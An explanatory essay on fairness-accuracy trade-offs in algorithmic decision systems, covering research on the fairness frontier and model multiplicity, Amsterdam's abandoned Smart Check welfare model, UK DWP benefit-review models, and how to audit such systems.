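The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of designs for which nobody can improve fairness or accuracy without worsening the other. Suppose a clinic has four designs to choose from:

| | Error rate, north | Error rate, south | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design 1** | 8% | 18% | 10 points |
| **Design 2** | 12% | 16% | 4 points |
| **Design 3** | 14% | 20% | 6 points |
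| **Design 4** | 18% | 18% | 0 points |

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) compares designs by each group's error rate and the gap between the two rates. One design beats another if it is no worse on any of these three figures and better on at least one. Design 2 beats Design 3 on all three, so a clinic that uses Design 3 could switch to Design 2 and narrow the gap while lowering both groups' error rates. No design beats Design 1, 2 or 4, so these three make up the frontier.

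The choice among those three depends on values. If the groups are the same size, someone who wants the fewest errors overall will pick Design 1. Someone who wants to protect whichever group fares worst will pick Design 2, and someone who cares only about the gap will pick Design 4.

### What fairness cost in bail decisions

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known estimate of a large loss from fairness constraints in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County and trained their own model, without race, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared had to detain 30% of defendants.

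The rule that prevented the most violent crime used one cut-off for everyone. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants. The researchers then looked for the safest rule that satisfied each of three constraints:

| Constraint | Share of detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
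|---|---|---|
| **Equal detention rates** | 17% | 9% |
| **Equal false positive rates** | 14% | 7% |
| **Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions** | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detentions is fixed, each lower-risk person whom the court detains takes the place of a higher-risk person whom it releases.

The estimates also rely on a fixed label, which counts recorded arrests as violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that arrests for serious crimes are less prone to bias than arrests for minor ones. The later finding that arrest rates for violence differ widely between cities weakens this argument, and the true figure could be higher or lower than 9%. The estimates are also based on jailing defendants flagged as risky. The researchers point out that a court could require community supervision instead, which would make each mistake less harmful.

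### What it cost in public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no cost in four settings where a public body or charity could help only some of those in need:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year.
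- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador most likely to drop out.
- DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms, had a third of its projects go unfunded. (The researchers imagined a scheme to help 1,000 of them, using public data.)

In each setting, the researchers kept the number of places fixed, measured accuracy as precision (the share of selections that were right) and judged fairness by comparing true positive rates across groups. Without adjustment, the models heavily favoured some groups. In Johnson County, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for White people than for others.

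The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise true positive rates on past data, and tested these cut-offs on later cases. The disparities shrank substantially. Average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant. One point is still up to 5 of the 500 people in Johnson County, or 100 of the 10,000 students, so whether the change is "negligible" depends partly on the size of the programme.

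These results don't necessarily contradict the bail study, because the same loss can look small as a drop in precision and much larger as a percentage increase in violent crime. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants. Of those detained, 100 would have committed a violent crime, and 70 of those released commit one. A 9% increase in violent crimes by released defendants means about six more, while precision among the detained falls by only two points, from 33% to 31%.

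Some of the difference may still be real. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that making a short list fairer loses few correct selections, because people near the cut-off in every group are likely to have the outcome. Suppose that 50% of one group and 48% of another near the cut-off will return to jail. Moving 40 of the 500 places from the first group to the second loses less than one correct selection on average. The researchers expect larger losses where an institution selects a larger share of people, or where its data predict much worse for one group. They did not test these explanations, but the one about list length fits the comparison between bail, where the court detained 30% of defendants, and San Salvador, where the list covered about 3% of students.

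The loss of accuracy also depends on how much of the gap a designer wants to close. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports experiments that gradually increased the weight given to fairness in training. On data from MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, accuracy held fairly steady at first and dropped visibly only when that weight was large. On a German credit dataset with just 1,000 cases, the results were erratic. An institution should therefore calculate how much accuracy it would lose by halving a gap as well as by closing it, and be wary of either figure if it has little data.

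### Estimating the frontier

A poor method can make fairness look more expensive than it is, as when the constraints in the tax study gave up revenue without achieving equality. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error rate that any method could achieve at each level of fairness. They start from this formula, where λ (lambda) is the price of unfairness:

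minimise: error rate + λ × gap between groups

They show that every design on the frontier is the solution for some value of λ, so raising λ step by step traces the whole curve. For a gap in selection rates, each solution is simply a pair of cut-offs:

cut-off for the group selected more often = ½ + λ ÷ (2 × that group's share of the population)

cut-off for the other group = ½ − λ ÷ (2 × that group's share of the population)

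If the groups are the same size and λ is 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers can estimate the error rate and the gap at those cut-offs using only each person's group and probability of having the outcome.

They compared their curve with existing fairness methods on artificial data, image labels and census incomes. At the same level of fairness, nearly all the other methods made more errors than the estimated minimum. The exception calculates a different kind of lower limit. Many made unnecessary errors even without a fairness requirement, so some of the errors that people attribute to fairness may come from the method. However, the estimate treats both kinds of error as equally bad and takes the label as given, so it would not have revealed that group B's true benefit was 11.

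Systems already in use may be well short of the frontier. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) compares a hospital's algorithm with alternatives that use standard methods such as linear regression and random forests. The alternatives were more accurate for both Black and White patients and narrowed the gap between them. In the main analysis, the evidence was strong enough to reject the claim that accuracy required the disparity, although in one version of the test it was not. Molinari and Liu (2025) also found fairer and more accurate alternatives to hospital care-management algorithms in *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier*, a later version of the paper that defined the frontier above.

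Selective labels make such comparisons harder. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) handle this by assuming that the missing outcomes all favor the current rule. Suppose a lender's current rule and a new rule disagree about 100 applicants in each group, and 30 of the outcomes in each group are missing. Among the other 70, the new rule is right about 55 and the current rule about 15. Even if the current rule was right about all 30 missing cases, it would be right about only 45 of the 100, compared with 55 for the new rule. The new rule is therefore more accurate for both groups. If its gap in selection rates is also no wider, the lender has no fairness or accuracy reason to keep the current rule.

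The paper shows how to construct the new rule with the largest guaranteed improvement. This version of the method works only for yes-or-no outcomes and gaps in selection rates, and it needs some records of both yes and no outcomes for every type of applicant. A bank that had never lent to people without a credit history could not use it for them. The researchers have not yet applied it to real data.

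### Equally accurate models that select different people

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and half of each group are qualified. Model 1 wrongly selects 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women. Model 2 wrongly selects 10 men and 10 women, and wrongly rejects 10 of each. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, but Model 1 selects 70 men and 30 women, while Model 2 selects 50 of each.

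Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. It arises because many patterns fit the same records about equally well, and chance helps determine which one a model learns. Training usually involves random steps, such as choosing which records to learn from and in what order. Repeating the training can produce a model with similar accuracy but a different gap in selection rates.

A company can use this to look for a less discriminatory model:

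1. Decide how accurate a model must be to meet the company's needs.
2. Train many models, changing the random choices each time, and discard those that are not accurate enough.
3. Among the rest, choose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates.
4. Check its accuracy and its gap on data that played no part in the search.

Sceptics object that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be a little fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when the expected improvement from one more model is no longer worth the cost of training it:

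stop when: expected reduction in the gap ≤ cost of one more model ÷ value of reducing the gap by one point

If a model costs $500 to train and the company values narrowing the gap by one point at $10,000, it should stop when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.05 points. The company can't know the expected reduction exactly, so the researchers calculate an upper limit from the models it has already trained. The company could show this calculation to a court as evidence that it had searched long enough. On public credit and housing datasets, the true gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10.

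### How far a search can go

The model with the smallest gap out of 60 may partly have been lucky with the test data, so the last step of the search needs fresh data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, illustrate the problem with a rule that selects everyone in the old records who turned out well, and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new data, but it is useless to a lender. They conclude that a court can't judge an alternative by its measured results alone, and must also ask whether it is reasonable to expect the model to work on future applicants. A simple model is usually more likely to do so than a complicated one that fits the old records perfectly.

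When qualification rates differ between groups, a model's accuracy also limits how small the gap in selection rates can be. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 50% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified. A perfect model has a 30-point gap in selection rates, and each mistake can narrow it by at most 0.1 points. A model that is 90% accurate makes 200 mistakes, so its gap can't be smaller than 10 points. At 85% accuracy the gap could be zero, but only if every mistake narrowed it.

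Within these limits, Laufer and colleagues find that a model with a smaller gap exists in most reasonable settings. Finding one is *NP-hard* in general, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but they argue that this will rarely be a serious obstacle in practice. In some of their tests on real data, randomly generating alternative models reduced the gap for new cases without worsening performance.

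Retraining may still fail to produce a fair enough model. In Johnson County, every model Rodolfa and colleagues tried had a significant racial disparity until they adjusted the cut-offs. Separate cut-offs for racial groups can face the legal objections described earlier, so a county might have to look for better features or a different target instead. Hays and colleagues also see retraining as only one part of a search, in which a company can work on other parts of the design if more retraining is unlikely to help. In the comparison of hospital labels, changing the label altered more decisions than switching between similarly accurate models.

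Multiplicity also raises a question of fairness to individuals. A qualified woman whom Model 1 rejects might have got the job under Model 2. Both models are equally accurate, so the company would need a reason other than accuracy for preferring Model 1.

### Making one group worse off to reach parity

Design 4 in the clinic example closes the gap by raising the error rate for both groups. Compared with Design 2, the rate rises from 12% to 18% in the north and from 16% to 18% in the south. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and many people object that equality of this kind helps nobody.

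The objection also applies to real systems. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) reports that fairness techniques can worsen predictions of hospital deaths, long stays and readmissions. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom Cofone quotes, warns that equalising error rates could increase the total burden on communities of colour if the number of mistakes rises enough.

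Levelling down is less of a danger when the number of places is fixed and selection is a benefit. If Johnson County takes 40 places from one group, another group gains them. The danger is much greater for a clinic with enough scans for everyone who needs one, since making the model worse for northern patients doesn't help southern ones.

Even there, levelling down is sometimes the only way to close a gap with the information available. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that lowering accuracy for both groups for the sake of fairness can be justified only if the inputs are *group skewed*, meaning that one group has the higher error rate under both its own best design and the other group's. The clinic's inputs are group skewed because southern patients have the higher error rate under both Design 1, which is best for the north, and Design 2, which is best for the south.

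Suppose a new blood test made the inputs more informative about southern patients, and a fifth design had error rates of 14% in the north and 12% in the south. The inputs would no longer be skewed. The clinic could use the fifth design for five in every six patients, chosen at random, and Design 1 for the rest. Both groups would then have a 13% error rate, and southern patients would be better off than under any of the original four designs.

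In this result, "justified" means only that someone who cared enough about the gap could reasonably choose Design 4, not that the clinic should. The clinic might have a case for choosing Design 4 if the gap itself did harm, for instance if southern patients stopped coming because they believed the clinic served them worse. But it should first find out what the blood test would cost. It could also require that neither group's error rate rise above its current level, which would rule out moving from Design 2 to Design 4.

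## Testing and auditing the design in use

Most of the tests described so far used old records, and a design that passes them all can still fail on new cases. For example, from 2019 to 2023 Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, tested it for bias, corrected it, tried it on live applications and then abandoned it.

### What Smart Check predicted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to an investigator. Investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening, so that it would investigate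 fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city took the label "investigation-worthy" from 3,400 past investigations. The label could cover a serious mistake on the form as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff interpreted it subjectively.

The model's 15 inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The method, an *explainable boosting machine*, adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further checks. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether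 the case needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

### The first bias and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

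Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for this first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of blameless applicants** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Share of flags that were wrong** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among blameless applicants only (third row), they were 1.7 times as likely. The two figures differ because, in these data, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants counted as blameless, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. The city's measure therefore made the problem look smaller for the group with more recorded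 faults, even though some of those faults might have come from biased labels. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse.

To correct the bias, the data scientists *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the files are labelled investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to have 50 investigation-worthy cases. The other 60 Western files then count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western files as 1.25, which keeps each group's total at 100. Reweighting removes the link between nationality and the label, whether that link came from prejudice or from a real difference.

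It worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

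### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

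According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application in the pilot alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the comparison with caseworkers relies on earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot.

In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

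The city last edited the register entry in September 2025, but the entry still lists fairer treatment of groups, better selection and fewer needless checks as advantages of the system. An auditor who relied on the entry would not learn that the pilot had contradicted all three.

### Objections to the aim itself

Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had not. Its comments persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022, the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One longtime member, Anke van der Vliet, said recipients had more pressing problems, such as the cost of living and having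 to report every change in their circumstances.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought that better engineering could not fix the project. He warned that correcting for nationality would not protect migrant women, for example, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would have used similar data for a different objective.

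Defenders of the project reasonably replied that stopping it did not end the bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

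The pilot gave the city no good reason to prefer the model to its caseworkers, so stopping was reasonable. But the objection to the project's aim would have been valid even if every fairness measure had come out equal. The city council could have debated that objection in 2019, but its members did not learn of the project until the month the pilot was due to begin.

### Why a design can pass on old files and fail in use

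**The pilot may be too small.** Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 49 of the 800 women and 40 of the 800 men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The true rate for women could be anywhere from 18% lower than the rate for men to 84% higher. The city would need about 13,000 applicants, or eight such pilots, to reliably detect a real difference of 22%. The reversal of the bias may therefore have been partly due to chance, and another 12 months might not have settled the question.

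**The new cases may differ from the old ones.** More than half of Smart Check's training cases were investigation-worthy, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. Among all the people they screened, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. If the two populations differ only in how common such cases are, the scores can be converted by multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of an investigation-worthy case in use ÷ odds in training)

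With a rate of 50% in training and 7% in use, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, which is a chance of about 9%. The cut-off would have to rise to about 0.94 to keep its original meaning. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The low threshold explains the extra flags but not the reversed bias, whose cause nobody has established. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. If the old files made a group look 10 points riskier and the real gap among new applicants was only 4 points, removing all 10 would make the group look 6 points too safe.

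**Staff may behave differently.** An investigator's verdict had no effect on anyone during the first test but could delay someone's income in the pilot, so the same investigator might have judged the same file differently. Staff may also search harder when they know that a computer has flagged a case. The city wrote instructions and trained employees to guard against this.

**The system may create its own evidence.** This is called a *feedback loop*. Suppose the invented city gets 500 applications a month from the north and 500 from the south, and 10% of each contain an overpayment. Investigators choose cases at random within each district but start with more in the south. The data team counts every application that nobody investigated as correct:

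| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigations, first round** | 100 | 150 |
| **Overpayments found** | 10 | 15 |
| **Recorded rate** | 2% | 3% |
| **Investigations after retraining** | 50 | 200 |
| **Overpayments found** | 5 | 20 |
| **Recorded rate** | 1% | 4% |

After one round of retraining, the south looks four times as risky as the north, although nothing about the applicants has changed. The team could avoid this mistake by dividing by the number of investigations, which gives 10% everywhere. But if the city stopped investigating one district, it would have no results there with which to correct a wrong belief.

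A more general protection is to choose some cases at random. If the city used 50 of its 250 monthly investigations this way, it would have about 300 random results from each district after a year, enough to estimate each district's rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. It would find about two or three fewer overpayments a month, because 50 random applications would contain about five, while 50 just above the 0.15 cut-off would contain seven or eight. But roughly 45 of the 50 people chosen at random would have done nothing wrong, so the checks should be as light as possible.

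### The United Kingdom's test on Universal Credit

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review. The department said that staff would make all decisions. The reviews, known as Targeted Case Reviews, can find that a person receives too much or too little, or identify possible fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

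A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister answered that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Her answer is consistent with the test, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. But a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements may not see much difference, and an audit of only "fraud investigations" would miss the new model.

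The department can compare the model with its existing way of choosing claims. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, a National Audit Office report, found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% the department had expected. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a parliamentary committee's report, puts the savings at £581 million from 1.15 million reviews, or about £505 per review.

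Whether the model counts as an improvement depends on its label, which the department does not appear to have published. If the label is any incorrect payment, the model should also find people who get too little. If it is overpayment, or money recovered, finding those people does not count as a success. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit in 2025–26 at 8.5% of spending, about £6.7 billion. Across all its benefits, the department underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion through its own mistakes, and claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion through their own errors.

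The same report describes a dispute over labels. When someone fails to declare income from another benefit correctly, the department sometimes labels it a claimant error, even though its own records show the income. The head of the audit office thinks these are official errors. A model trained on the department's labels could learn to select people for review when the department could fix the problem by checking its own data.

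### What an older British model shows about monitoring

Since 2021 the department has used another model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official transparency record, staff receive a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, and they don't know which are which or that a model made the referral. These safeguards reduce the temptation to agree with the model and let the department compare the two groups fairly.

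By that comparison, the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk. The record doesn't give the two rates behind this ratio, so it's unclear how many flagged people had made acceptable requests. If staff refuse 2% of random requests and 6% of flagged ones, 94 of every 100 flagged people had made an acceptable request. If the rates are 20% and 60%, only 40 had. DWP told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, and credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud.

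Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal review in February 2024 found significant disparities for every protected characteristic analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. In a later assessment, DWP argued that some disparities are to be expected because fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances and fraud risk varies between types of claim. That could be true, but the same argument could be used to excuse any gap. DWP's explanation can be checked against the random group. If staff refuse requests in that group equally often for two groups of people, but the model flags one of them far more, differences in fraud risk are unlikely to be the reason, provided staff judge both fairly.

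Outsiders cannot run this check because the data, the model's structure and the number of cases are withheld from the record. IMA (2026), the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw confidential material on a site visit and came away assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Results could still be unequal, because other inputs can carry the same information.

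### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check data quality and document the design, and public bodies that use them must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That month, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) wrote in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a political agreement had postponed the high-risk requirements while officials complete standards and guidance. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying the requirements until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, but the final text may set different dates.

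New York City has required bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark and does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance, so an audit of a tool that chose applicants at random would be likely to show similar selection rates across groups.

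Several US federal agencies have dropped their rules on unequal effects since 2025, although employment law still has such rules. British law is less specific. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the rules "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates them.

### How an audit can certify the wrong objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective can certify an unfair policy. They call this process *bias laundering*, in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a technical test and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. They want every auditor to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision.

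Their main example is the hospital software that predicted costs, but they confuse the effect of a better label with the larger result of the simulation described earlier. The effect of a better label is smaller but still supports their argument, since an audit of how well the software predicted costs would have found little wrong.

The Smart Check case suggests that fairness scores are still useful, because they revealed the bias that made the city stop, even though they did not address the Participation Council's objection. An auditor needs to examine the objective before the scores.

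### An audit that starts with the objective

Before looking at any results, the auditor should ask for:

- the document that set the goal, with the alternatives that officials rejected and the objections they received
- the definition of the label, the instructions to the people who assigned it, and a random sample of their files
- the reason for each input and for the cut-off, and a description of what happens to someone after a flag
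- every version of the model with the data used to train and test it, including versions that failed
- contracts that guarantee access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing, if a supplier is involved.

Old versions are easy to lose. When Amsterdam reran its analyses for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data.

If the objective is defensible, the auditor can go on to these comparisons:

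| Compare | To find out |
|---|---|
| **Recorded labels with reopened files, by group** | Whether the label means the same thing for everyone |
| **The model with current staff, a simple rule and random selection, at the same number of cases** | Whether the model is worth having |
| **Old cases with the newest ones** | Whether the applicants or the meaning of a score have changed |
| **Groups and important combinations of groups, on several measures, with margins of error** | Who bears the mistakes, and whether the sample is large enough to tell |
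| **Staff who know about a flag with staff who don't** | Whether human review is independent |
| **Blameless people who were flagged with those who were not** | What a mistake costs in delay, lost income or abandoned claims |

A live test should begin in *shadow mode*, where the model scores new applications but staff decide without seeing the scores. Staff need to check a random sample of the applications that neither they nor the model flagged, to find cases that both missed. Flags should not affect anyone until these checks are done, and should affect only a limited number of people at first. The auditor should repeat the comparisons after any change in the model, the benefit rules or the action that follows a flag.

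Officials should agree before the test on what would make them stop, because afterwards they will have money and reputations at stake. These findings should be enough:

1. Nobody with the authority to do so has approved the objective, or the people affected have raised an objection that officials cannot answer.
2. The label is wrong much more often for one group, and the agency can't correct it.
3. The model does no better than current practice or a simpler rule. Smart Check failed this test.
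4. A group faces a larger burden of mistakes than officials had said they would accept, or the sample is too small to rule this out. In the second case, the agency can return to shadow mode and collect more cases.
5. People can't learn that they were flagged, or can't get an error corrected before they lose money.
6. The agency or its supplier will not let an independent auditor see the evidence.

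An agency that stops using a model should also decide what replaces it. If the old process is biased too, as in Amsterdam, the agency should audit its caseworkers by the same standards as the model and publish the results.
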